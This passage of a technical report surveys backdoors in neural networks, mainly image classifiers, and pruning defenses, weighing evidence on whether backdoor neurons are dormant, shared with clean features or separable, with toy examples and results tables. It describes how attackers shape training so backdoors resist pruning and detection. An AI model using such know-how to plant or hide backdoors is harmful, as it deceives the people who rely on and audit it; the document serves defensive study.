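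Some support comes from backdoors that model owners plant as watermarks, so that they can recognize stolen copies. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) first examined an ordinary watermark in a network with 32 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. The watermark activated fewer neurons than clean digits did, and different ones. The paper then added a training term, applied at several layers, that rewards the network for mixing its representations of watermarked inputs and clean inputs of the target class. With this term, the activation patterns became similar.

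Jia and colleagues pruned stolen copies of networks that carried entangled watermarks. A thief makes such a copy by training a new network on the original's answers to clean inputs. Deleting the neurons least active on clean inputs brought watermark success below 20% only after clean accuracy had dropped by more than 40 percentage points. The test has no ordinary watermark as a control, because ordinary watermarks rarely survive the copying. On handwritten digits, watermark success in the copy was 0.3% for the ordinary watermark and 66% for the entangled one.

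### Similar representations and shared causal work

Similar average activations do not show that the backdoor and the clean task depend on the same neurons. Suppose the three-neuron network has its original scores, h1 for A and h2 + h3 for B, and now produces these activations. Each of the two triggered patterns occurs half the time.

| Input | Activations | A score | B score | Output | Output after deleting h3 |
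|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class A | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | A | A |
| Clean, class B | (1, 3, 1) | 1 | 4 | B | B |
| Triggered, first pattern | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 2 | B | A |
| Triggered, second pattern | (1, 6, 0) | 1 | 6 | B | B |

The triggered inputs have the same average activations as clean inputs of class B, (1, 3, 1), so no neuron's average differs between the two. Yet deleting h3 halves attack success and changes no clean output, so clean inputs of class B activate h3 but their outputs don't depend on it.

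Zhong and colleagues' term is stricter than a comparison of averages because it measures how far each triggered image lies from the target class's average. It would therefore penalize both triggered patterns in the table. If that distance reached zero for every triggered image, later layers would process each one just as they would an average member of the target class.

But the match would still cover only one layer. An earlier neuron might fire only for the trigger and add enough to make the later representation look like the target class. Deleting that neuron would then remove the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy, even if the later representations matched closely. A loss term applied at several layers, like the one in Jia and colleagues' watermarks, makes this less likely.

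Representation and function can also diverge in networks unrelated to backdoors. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed mathematically for two-layer linear networks, and in simulations for nonlinear ones, that networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute similar functions with different representations. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that standard similarity measures describe what a population of neurons does collectively, but not how the computation is distributed among them.

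Jia and colleagues' watermarked network was built to resist pruning, but its watermarked inputs were still easy to tell apart from clean ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, an outlier detector applied to the last hidden layer flagged 99.9% of watermarked inputs, though it also flagged enough clean inputs to lower accuracy by 7 points.

For this reason, merged clusters provide little information about neurons. In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, Doan, Lao and Li (2021) penalized a statistical distance between the representations of clean and triggered inputs. The two clusters were clearly separate without the penalty but merged when it was applied. The paper's main experiments test whether defenses can detect the attack and don't show what deleting neurons would do.

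*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) points out that inspecting representations gives only observational evidence, and that a causal claim requires intervening on the network. Even a measure of each unit's contribution can mislead. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), removing three top-ranked features failed to suppress a language model's backdoor.

A direct test of sharing would need two interventions on the same neuron. First, the experimenter runs a triggered image through the network but resets the neuron to its activation on the same image without the trigger. If the correct label returns, the trigger was working through that neuron. Second, the experimenter deletes the neuron and measures accuracy on clean images. A shared neuron affects both results. For example, when the trigger raises h2 from 1 to 4, resetting h2 to 1 restores the answer A,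 and deleting h2 makes the network misclassify clean inputs of class B. Because other neurons can often compensate for a missing one, the experimenter would have to repeat both interventions on groups of neurons and compare them with random groups of the same size. Neither Tan and Shokri nor Zhong and colleagues ran such a test.

Separability is harder to settle than sharing. Write acc(S) and asr(S) for clean accuracy and attack success after the defender deletes a set S of neurons, and acc₀ for clean accuracy before any deletion. If the defender will accept a loss of at most ε, the best possible result is

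the minimum of asr(S) over all sets S with acc(S) ≥ acc₀ − ε.

A pruning curve tests only the sets of neurons that one ranking generates, which in a layer of 512 neurons is at most 512 of the 2^512 possible sets. Finding one set that works, as in Zhong and colleagues' network without the entanglement term, shows that the backdoor is separable, but finding none doesn't show that it is inseparable, because another ranking may still succeed.

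*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests pruning defenses against DFST, which it classes among attacks aimed at hidden representations. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning left the attack's success rate at 93.8%. Deleting neurons that are sensitive to adversarial noise reduced it to 3.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.6%. The comparison did not include Tan and Shokri's or Zhong and colleagues' attacks, so those backdoors may also be removable with a better ranking of which neurons to prune.

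## Overlap measured in networks poisoned without any attempt to hide it

An attacker who controls the loss can push the backdoor and the clean task onto the same neurons. Ordinary poisoning only alters some of the training examples, so training determines where the backdoor ends up. It was in dormant neurons in the 2018 face and speech networks, but in active ones in Veldanda and Garg's sunglasses network. Since both outcomes are possible, it matters how often ordinary training produces shared neurons and how much each task depends on them.

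### Deleting one filter at a time

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deleted filters one at a time and recorded the effect on both tasks. A filter is a neuron as this report uses the word, but Li and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight.

Let F(x; θ) be the network's output for input x with weights θ, let θ₋f be the same weights with filter f set to zero, and let L be the classification loss. The clean loss change is

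CLC(f) = E[L(F(x; θ₋f), y)] − E[L(F(x; θ), y)],

where y is the correct label and E is the average over a test set. The backdoor loss change is

BLC(f) = E[L(F(δ(x); θ₋f), t)] − E[L(F(δ(x); θ), t)],

where δ(x) is the input with the trigger added and t is the attacker's label. A positive value means that the network does worse at that task without the filter. Two thresholds then sort the filters into four types.

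| Type of filter | Clean loss change | Backdoor loss change |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Small | Large |
| Clean | Large | Small |
| Hybrid | Large | Large |
| Redundant | Small | Small |

The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, each with one of six backdoors: BadNets, Trojan, Blend, WaNet, an input-aware attack that makes a different trigger for each image, and a clean-label attack, whose poisoned examples keep their true labels. For filters in shallow and deep layers, the two loss changes were plotted against each other. Li and colleagues conclude that backdoor and clean computation can overlap within a filter, because both changes were positive for some filters. Most backdoor filters also had larger weights than clean filters with the same clean loss change. That fits the idea that such filters hold extra weights for the backdoor, and Li and colleagues built a pruning method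 on it.

The amount of overlap is hard to judge from this. Li and colleagues don't give values for the two thresholds or report what share of filters is hybrid. They count any filter above zero on both axes as evidence of overlap, but some filters will land there by chance, because deleting a redundant filter slightly raises or lowers each loss. If those changes were random and independent, a quarter of the redundant filters would look hybrid.

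A filter may not carry the backdoor even if its value is reliably positive. In the three-neuron network, the score for A is h1 and the score for B is h2 + h3. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the labeled class's score minus the other class's score. Deleting each neuron in turn changes the losses as follows.

| Deleted neuron | Clean loss change | Backdoor loss change if the trigger raises h3 | Backdoor loss change if the trigger raises h2 |
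|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.41 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| h2 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 2.00 |
| h3 | 0 | 1.19 | 0 |

When the trigger raises h3, the backdoor lies entirely in h3, and the network still outputs B on triggered inputs after h2 is removed. Yet removing h2 increases both losses, because h2 adds to the score for B with or without the trigger. Any neuron that supports the attacker's target class will tend to look hybrid in this way. Only the size of the change in backdoor loss distinguishes such a neuron from one that carries the backdoor (0.19 for h2 against 2.00 for h3), so the missing thresholds are a serious gap.

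Li and colleagues also keep a version of the assumption they criticize. They divide the network's weights into clean, backdoor and shared ones, then disregard the shared ones because they consider the two tasks highly independent, since attackers design backdoors to leave clean accuracy unchanged. They therefore treat a hybrid filter as a mixture of clean weights and backdoor weights, with no weight serving both tasks. But unchanged clean accuracy shows only that the network can do both tasks, and the pruning-aware face network of 2018 did both with the same active neurons. Even if no weight is shared, a filter adds up the contributions of all its weights and the next layer receives one mixed signal, so a hybrid filter is still a shared neuron for a defender who prunes whole filters.

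### Unlearning the clean task and the backdoor

Another approach is to damage each task separately and see which neurons change. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, did this by running training in reverse, so that each step raises the loss. In clean unlearning, they raised the loss on clean images until the network performed poorly on them, for example at 10% accuracy. In poison unlearning, they started again from the backdoored network and raised the loss on triggered images until the attack failed. For each neuron k, they added up how far its weights had moved:

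NWC(k) = Σᵢ |wₖᵢ(after) − wₖᵢ(before)|.

They compared the two sets of changes in the last convolutional layer of PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. They plotted the results for four attacks: BadNets, WaNet, and two that make a separate trigger for each image, SSBA and an input-aware attack. In all four, the neurons that changed most in clean unlearning also tended to change most in poison unlearning, a correlation they call strong.

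Shared neurons would produce this correlation, but other mechanisms might too. Clean unlearning only has to make the network misclassify clean images, and in a backdoored network an easy way to do that may be to push them toward the attacker's class through the backdoor's own neurons. The activations are compatible with this explanation. Clean unlearning mainly raised the neurons' activations on triggered images, poison unlearning mainly lowered them, and both changed activations on clean images only slightly. Lin and colleagues interpret the same data as a sign that clean and triggered activations jointly determine performance on both tasks.

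The correlation is some evidence against strict dormancy. Clean unlearning, like fine-tuning on clean data, should not change a silent ReLU neuron's weights unless changes in earlier layers activate it. But this is less certain at the layer they chose, because they added a ReLU there to measure activations. A neuron recorded as silent may be passing negative values onward and receiving gradient.

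Deleting neurons measures more directly how much clean accuracy is lost when a backdoor is removed. Lin and colleagues ranked neurons by how much clean unlearning had changed them, then set the weights of the top ones to zero, adding neurons until attack success was at most 0.05%. In a second version, they zeroed only the 70% of the selected neurons' weights that had changed most. The table gives clean accuracy in percent. LF is an attack whose trigger is a smooth, low-frequency pattern.

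| Attack | Before | All weights of the selected neurons zeroed | Most-changed 70% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 | 69.5 | 80.9 |
| Blend | 93.5 | 76.1 | 82.7 |
| LF | 93.2 | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| SSBA | 92.9 | 74.6 | 83.1 |

Removing the backdoor by zeroing whole neurons lowered clean accuracy by 17 to 22 points. Zeroing only some of their weights lowered it by 10 or 11 points, which fits Li and colleagues' view that filters mix clean and backdoor weights. But a ranking based on clean unlearning favors neurons that affect the clean loss, so it probably exaggerates how much clean accuracy a defender must give up. The stopping rule is also strict, since most defenders would accept an attack success rate well above 0.05%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which lets the zeroed weights become nonzero again, returned the partly zeroed networks to about 91% accuracy, with attack success between 2% and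 8%.

Lin and colleagues ranked neurons by how much the trigger changed their activation, then checked how well other rankings picked out the same neurons. At every fraction of neurons they tried, the ranking from clean unlearning matched the trigger ranking more closely than the 2018 ranking by clean activation did. Low activity on clean images was therefore the poorer guide to which neurons the trigger affects, although an affected neuron need not contribute to the attacker's output.

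### Trigger features and target-class features by layer

If a trigger works by activating the target class's neurons, triggered images should produce activations similar to those of target-class images. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) measured this similarity because its detector depends on the similarity being low. The detector suppresses the features of each candidate target class while it searches for triggers, and this would also hide a backdoor that relied on those features.

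For each class, they learned a mask that keeps the features the network needs to recognize the class and removes the rest. They then used the mask to compute the cosine similarity between triggered images from other classes and clean images of the target class, counting negative values as zero. A value of 1 means two activation vectors point in the same direction. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10 at four depths, followed by two baselines for the deepest layer: images of other classes without the trigger, and target-class images compared with one another.

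| Attack | 5th layer | 9th | 13th | 17th | Other classes, no trigger | Target class with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| One pixel | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blend | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Label-consistent | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
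| WaNet | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Input-aware | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Bpp | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that overlap is generally low and falls with depth, except for the input-aware attack and Bpp, which reduces the number of colors in the image. That is roughly right, but WaNet's similarity rises until the 13th layer before it drops, and similarity for BadNets, chessboard and the label-consistent attack rises slightly again at the end.

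For six of the eight attacks, triggered images were slightly less similar to the target class in the deepest layer than untriggered images were, by 0.01 to 0.07. The network still gave them the target label, even though their internal features had, if anything, moved away from that class. For the other two, the trigger raised similarity, by 0.34 for the input-aware attack and 0.37 for Bpp.

The three-neuron network produces both patterns. Clean inputs of class A, with activations (2, 1, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.80 with clean inputs of class B, with activations (1, 2, 0). If a trigger added to class A inputs raises h3, which clean inputs never activate, their similarity to clean class B inputs falls to 0.48. If it instead raises h2, the shared neuron, the similarity rises to 1. By this measure, six of the backdoors, including all five that work only by altering training data, look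 more like the case with a separate neuron.

The attacks with high overlap differ from the others in more than their triggers. Yang and colleagues trained WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp on PreAct-ResNet18 and the other five on ResNet-18. WaNet and the input-aware attack also let the attacker control training. Architecture alone cannot explain the high values, though, because WaNet's trigger did not raise similarity in the deepest layer of its PreAct-ResNet18.

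A backdoor could also share neurons with classes other than the target, even when triggered images have low similarity to the target class. For example, a trigger that makes the network label a cat as "dog" could work through neurons the network also uses for trucks, which would lower the image's measured similarity to dogs. The measure also doesn't involve deleting any features, so it cannot show which of the differing features the attacker's output depends on.

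The content of the trigger can also raise the overlap. Yang and colleagues blended random crops of a dog's face into images of other classes, with "dog" as the target. As the crops became more opaque, the poisoned images' similarity to the dog class rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 that dog images had with one another. An image containing a nearly opaque piece of a dog's face would probably resemble dog images in a clean network too, so the backdoor doesn't account for the whole increase.

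### Four ordinary networks and one pruning rule

Tan and Shokri found resistant networks by accident while preparing controls for adversarial embedding. They trained two architectures on two datasets with ordinary poisoning, then pruned each network by activation gap. The table shows how much clean accuracy had changed by the time the backdoor was gone.

| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy when the backdoor was gone | Separation of poisoned and clean examples |
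|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | Almost unchanged | 0.998 |
| DenseNet | GTSRB | About 8% lower | 0.997 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | Below 40% | 0.979 |
| VGG | GTSRB | Below 40% | 0.997 |

In the two resistant networks, early pruning lowered clean accuracy without a matching fall in attack success. Each architecture was easy to repair on one dataset and resistant on the other, so neither architecture nor dataset alone explains the result. With only one network per combination, chance differences between training runs could also explain it. Still, pruning failed on two of the four networks even though the poisoning made no attempt to hide the backdoor, which is a substantial finding.

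The last column comes from a different defense, which sorts the training examples labeled with the target class into two clusters by their representations. The score, an adjusted Rand index, is 1 if the clusters separate poisoned from clean examples perfectly and about 0 if they do no better than chance. All four networks scored close to 1, so their representations separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly. Yet two of them had no small set of high-gap neurons that a defender could delete without much loss of accuracy on clean images.

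One explanation is that the neurons that respond most to the trigger also serve the clean task, so deleting them reduces accuracy. The backdoor may also have been spread over many neurons, each with a modest gap, that together clearly separate triggered images from clean ones. Localization would then fail whether or not the neurons were shared. The ranking could also mislead the defender. Triggered images all receive the target label, while the clean images used for comparison come from every class, so neurons that only support the target class can show large gaps. The early results fit the last two explanations better than heavy sharing, because deleting heavily shared neurons should have weakened the attack along with clean accuracy.

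### Poisoned examples that keep their true labels

A clean-label attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, without changing the labels. Riaño and colleagues argue that such poisoning has to produce shared neurons, and that this is why pruning failed on their spiking networks.

Riaño and colleagues used data from event cameras, which record when and where brightness changes instead of taking whole frames. Their triggers changed only the timing of these events. The strongest trigger on N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, squeezed a whole recording into one of 16 time steps. The team applied the 2018 rule, with its 4-point limit, to the last spiking layer before the classifier, using 2,000 clean recordings. The table gives losses in percentage points, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors for the losses in attack success.

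| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy lost | Attack success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (digits) | Convolutional | 4 | 0 |
| N-MNIST (digits) | Transformer | 4 | 0 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | Convolutional | 5 | 25 ± 14 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | Transformer | 5 | 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | Convolutional | 4 | 12 ± 11 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | Transformer | 4 | 28 ± 27 |

The standard errors are large enough that the three nonzero losses may reflect a few unusual runs. Riaño and colleagues argue that the trigger shares neurons with clean inputs because a clean-label attacker never edits the weights, so the network must learn the trigger with neurons already in use.

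That reasoning fails because an attacker who mislabels examples also supplies only data, and training changes the weights. Mislabeled examples still produced backdoors in dormant neurons in the 2018 face and speech networks. If clean labels lead to more sharing, the cause must be something in what the network learns from the examples.

The experiments cannot isolate such a cause because they include no network poisoned with the same trigger and false labels. Each network also learned the clean task before any poisoned data was introduced, after 54 epochs on DVS-Gesture, so its neurons were already used for clean inputs when training on the trigger began. That could increase sharing regardless of the labels.

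The timing trigger suggests another explanation. In the N-MNIST convolutional network, an outlier test on firing rates in the same layer perfectly separated poisoned training examples from clean ones of the same class. The layer therefore responded differently to the trigger, even though pruning the layer changed nothing. A spiking neuron can fire at most once per time step, so putting all the input in one step probably lowers firing rates across much of the layer. The network could then detect the trigger from reduced activity, much as the three-neuron network does when the trigger lowers h1. Deleting dormant neurons would not help against such a backdoor under any labeling scheme.

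Measurements on image networks are a rough check on the claim, and they don't support it. Of the eight attacks Yang and colleagues measured, the label-consistent attack, which keeps true labels, had the widest gap in the deepest layer, with a similarity of 0.22 between triggered images and the target class and 0.77 among target-class images. But this attack also distorts the poisoned images to make their ordinary features harder to use, which may make the network rely more on the trigger.

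Fine-pruning results support the same conclusion. In Li, Jiang and Yi's tests on CIFAR-10, clean-label backdoors did not consistently survive fine-pruning better than mislabeled ones, which they should have done if they were confined to working neurons and this protected them. Attack success after fine-pruning was 36% for a label-consistent attack and 24% for SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays faint stripes. Among mislabeled attacks, it was 25% for BadNets, 63% for Trojan and 76% for Blend. Feature Collision, whose poisoned examples also have plausible labels, still succeeded 98% of the time, but its attacker deliberately shapes the examples' hidden representations.

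Lin and colleagues found a similar order, with 26% for SIG, 57% for BadNets and 99% for Blend. However, fine-pruning includes retraining, and in their tests retraining alone reduced SIG to 2%. For SIG, they poisoned 10% of the training set, which in a ten-class dataset with equal classes is every image of the target class. The network had no clean examples of that class to learn from until retraining. Clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 90.8%, and learning ordinary target-class features may have displaced the trigger.

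### When ordinary features compete with the trigger

True labels do change what the network has to learn. Suppose its score for the target class, relative to the alternatives, is a + b, where a comes from the ordinary content of the image and b from the trigger. With the loss log(1 + e^(−(a + b))), the gradient that pushes b upward has size

1 / (1 + e^(a + b)).

At the start, b is zero. In a mislabeled image, the ordinary content is evidence against the target label, so a might be −4 and the gradient 0.98. For a correctly labeled image of the target class, a might be 4 and the gradient only 0.02. The network already classifies the second image correctly, so that image's gradient for learning the trigger is about 55 times smaller. But when the attacker later puts the trigger on an image of another class, where a is −4, b must exceed 4 for the attack to work.

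In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe this competition as entanglement between ordinary features and trigger features. They studied attackers who can poison only part of a victim's data, such as a few examples, a few classes or images from a different source. They argue that networks use every feature that helps during training, so a backdoor learned with the help of ordinary features weakens when the attacker applies the trigger to images that lack them.

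To test this, they added faint noise to the poisoned images before adding the trigger. They chose the noise so that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, could no longer tell an image's class. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16 network, when all the poisoned images came from the target class and kept their labels, the noise raised attack success by 187% for BadNets and 150% for Blend, relative to the same attacks without it. The network learned the trigger better when the ordinary features were less useful, as the gradient calculation would predict.

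Competition can also occur when the poisoned images are mislabeled. Attack success also fell when Li, Sun and colleagues drew the poisoned images from fewer classes, including a single class other than the target. A network trained on mislabeled cats with a trigger can learn to respond to cat features and the trigger together, and may then fail to respond when the trigger appears on a ship. The degree of competition therefore depends on how much the ordinary content of the poisoned examples helps predict the attacker's label, and this varies even among mislabeled attacks.

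Features can still compete without sharing neurons. In the three-neuron network, suppose the attacker takes correctly labeled inputs of class B and adds a trigger that raises h3. Both h2 and h3 now push the output toward the correct class, and the more h2 contributes, the less training strengthens h3. The two features compete throughout, even though clean inputs never activate h3.

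## Pruning that looks for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones

The 2018 ranking fails against a backdoor that uses neurons active on clean inputs, but pruning may still work if the clean task doesn't need those neurons. The three-neuron network can illustrate this with new activations. The scores are still h1 for A and h2 + h3 for B, but h3 now fires equally strongly on all clean inputs, and the trigger adds 3 to it.

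| Input | Activations | A score | B score | Output | Output after deleting h2 | Output after deleting h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class A | (4, 0, 3) | 4 | 3 | A | A | A |
| Clean, class B | (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 5 | B | B | B |
| Triggered, class A | (4, 0, 6) | 4 | 6 | B | B | A |

On clean inputs, h1, h2 and h3 have average activations of 2.5, 1 and 3, so the 2018 rule would delete h3 last. Deleting h2 first changes no output, but deleting h1 next makes the network output B for every input. The defender has to stop there, with the backdoor intact. Yet deleting only h3 removes the backdoor without causing any errors on clean inputs. Dormancy fails in this network, but localization and separability hold, so the defender only needs a better way to find h3.

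### Trigger-activated change

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measured each neuron's response to the trigger by running the same images through the network with and without it. For neuron k in layer l, the trigger-activated change is

TAC(l, k) = (1/|D|) Σ ‖F(x) − F(δ(x))‖₂, summed over the images x in D,

where D is a set of test images, δ(x) is the image with the trigger added, and F is the map of outputs that the neuron produces. The double bars stand for the Euclidean length of the difference between the two maps.

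Tan and Shokri's activation gap compares two averages, and the clean average covers images of every class. Trigger-activated change compares each image with and without the trigger, which avoids some false alarms. In the original three-neuron network, a trigger that adds 3 to h3 produces activation gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, but trigger-activated changes of 0, 0 and 3. The measure also detects suppression, since a trigger that lowers h1 from 2 to 0 gives h1 a score of 2. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* uses a signed version, in which h1 scores −2 and increases on some images can cancel decreases on others.

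A neuron can score high whether or not it is dormant on clean inputs, and a high-scoring neuron is not always safe to delete. A neuron that fires only for the trigger scores high. But when the trigger raises h2 in the original network, h2 has the highest score, and deleting it halves clean accuracy.

In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that a few neurons in some layers had far higher scores than the rest. Xu, Liu and colleagues plotted the scores of 512 neurons in the layer before the classifier for a range of attacks. Scores in the backdoored networks were well above those in clean ones, and a few neurons again stood out.

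Xu and colleagues then deleted every neuron whose score exceeded a threshold. For all ten attacks they tested this way, some threshold gave low attack success and high clean accuracy, so these ten backdoors were separable. The method isn't a defense, because calculating the scores requires the trigger.

### Finding the neurons without the trigger

Information that training leaves in a network can be used in place of the trigger to find backdoor neurons. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues measured each neuron's largest output before the ReLU on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with and without the trigger. The two distributions were nearly identical in a typical clean neuron but formed two separate humps in a typical backdoor neuron.

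Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each neuron's output using a mean and variance recorded during training. If a share ρ of the training images carried the trigger, the recorded mean is approximately

(1 − ρ)μ + ρμ′,

where μ is the neuron's mean on clean images and μ′ its mean on triggered ones. A defender can estimate μ from a few clean images and subtract it, which leaves ρ(μ′ − μ). This difference is close to zero unless the neuron responds to the trigger. The method combines the differences in mean and variance into one score, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and deletes neurons that score more than three standard deviations above their layer's average.

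This calculation doesn't require μ to be zero, so the method can find active neurons as easily as dormant ones. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of seven attacks to between 0.6% and 7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, without retraining. Ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks. But the difference is proportional to ρ, which was 10% in these experiments. If the attacker poisoned 1% of the images and the neuron responded equally strongly, the difference would be a tenth as large.

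*Robust Backdoor Removal* (2025) starts from a complaint about earlier defenses, which is that their neuron scores often agree poorly with trigger-activated change. It estimates the change from clean data by finding the smallest shift s that, when added to the last hidden representation of every clean image, moves them all into class k:

minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + r_i) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

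Here r_i is the representation of image i, and w_k and w_j are the classifier's weights for the two classes. The attacker's class should need an unusually small shift. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the shift for that class correlated strongly with trigger-activated change across neurons.

We should expect some correlation even without a distinct group of backdoor neurons. Any trigger that sends images to class k has to move their representations in a direction that the classifier's weights favor, and the shift comes from those same weights. The method also retrains the network against the shift instead of deleting neurons, so it is stronger evidence that defenders can locate the change than that they can prune it away.

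### How the later methods choose neurons

Wu and Wang (2021) found in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* that small changes to a backdoored network's neurons can activate the backdoor without the trigger. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ within a limit ε to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. At the same limit, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network, and most of their errors were images misclassified as the attacker's target class.

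Adversarial neuron pruning gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then adjusts the masks to minimize

α L(m) + (1 − α) max L(m, δ, ξ),

where L(m) is the loss on clean images with the masks applied, and L(m, δ, ξ) is the same loss after the worst changes within the limit. Neurons whose masks fall below 0.2 are the ones to delete. With 500 clean images and no retraining, this brought five of six attacks on CIFAR-10 below 1% success, at an average cost of 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

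Wu and Wang attribute the sensitivity to dormancy, meaning that a backdoor neuron's output is close to zero on clean images and a small increase in its weights or bias makes it fire. But an active neuron can be just as sensitive. In the network at the start of this section, a 40% increase, the limit Wu and Wang used, raises h3 from 3 to 4.2. A clean input of class A then scores 4 for A and 4.2 for B, so the network classifies it as B. Reducing h1 by 40% causes the same error, so sensitivity alone doesn't identify the backdoor. The formula's first term keeps h1 from being pruned, because deleting h1 would ruin clean accuracy.

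Channel Lipschitz pruning, the defense in Zheng and colleagues' first paper, needs no data at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A trigger that alters few pixels but changes the network's answer should depend on neurons with large constants. For neuron k in layer l, an upper bound is

‖w_k‖ σ(W₁) σ(W₂) … σ(W_{l−1}),

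where w_k holds the neuron's own incoming weights and σ(W_i) is the most that layer i can stretch its input. All neurons in a layer share the later factors, so the defender only has to compare their own weights. The method deletes neurons whose value is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average, with u chosen in advance. In the BadNets network, this bound correlated strongly with trigger-activated change.

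That ranking doesn't use clean activation either, but an attacker can avoid large incoming weights. Tan and Shokri's rescaling trick should also work here, because it would make a backdoor neuron look insensitive without changing the network's outputs.

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first damaged the network on purpose by raising its loss on 500 clean images until accuracy was close to chance. They then froze the damaged weights and learned one mask per neuron to restore as much clean accuracy as possible. They suspected that neurons whose masks ended up near zero carried the backdoor, and deleted them from the original network.

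Li, Lyu and colleagues say that the recovery step repurposes dormant backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. They also report that the damaged network tends to give every clean image the attacker's label, so there may be a simpler explanation. If backdoor neurons push the network toward that label, turning them down is an obvious way to recover accuracy, whether or not they were dormant at the start.

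Magnitude-based pruning looks for neurons whose weights are larger than the clean task would explain. Li, Jiang and Yi, whose deletion experiments had found hybrid filters, learned masks that reduce the total size of the weights while keeping clean loss low. They learned these masks on a copy of the network whose performance on the clean task they had first weakened, because some attacks leave backdoor neurons with small weights. They learned a separate set of masks on the original network to protect neurons that matter for clean accuracy.

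Deleting 30 neurons from each network reduced average attack success across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 99% to 4%, while average clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. DFST still succeeded 20% of the time, and LIRA, which learns an almost invisible trigger, succeeded 10% of the time. The other eight attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time.

### How few neurons are enough

These counts are good evidence for localization. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18, so 30 neurons are about 0.6% of the total. Li, Lyu and colleagues reduced BadNets' success rate to 0.2% by deleting 41 neurons, and Blend's to 0.3% by deleting 28. By comparison, the 2018 defender had to prune at least two thirds of a layer before the backdoor failed.

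The number of neurons deleted is an upper limit on how many deletions are needed, not a count of backdoor neurons. Wu and Wang deleted 233 neurons in their run against Blend, while Li, Lyu and colleagues needed to delete only 42 when they applied the same method to the same attack. Both sets may include neurons that had nothing to do with the backdoor.

The choice of layer can matter more than the number of neurons pruned. In a small backdoored network for handwritten digits, Wu and Wang deleted two neurons from the second convolutional layer, which left attack success at 0.4% and clean accuracy at 99%. Deleting 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.4% and clean accuracy at 92.5%. The backdoor was therefore easy to separate from clean features in the convolutional layer, but removing it from the fully connected layer reduced clean accuracy. This is a reason for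 caution about the 2018 practice of pruning only the last convolutional layer.

Whether a backdoor looks separable from clean features can also depend on how the pruning method ranks neurons. Feature Collision, the attack that shapes its examples' hidden representations, still succeeded 75% of the time after adversarial neuron pruning, which lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that this backdoor shares neurons with clean features, but their own method deleted 155 neurons and cut attack success to 1.8%, while lowering clean accuracy by less than 4 points.

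### Fine-pruning against the newer rankings

Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning alone, fine-pruning and three of the newer methods: adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) and reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP). They used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. The table gives attack success in percent. The attacker only alters training data in the first five attacks, but also controls training in the last three.

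| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 44.0 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| Blend | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 58.0 |
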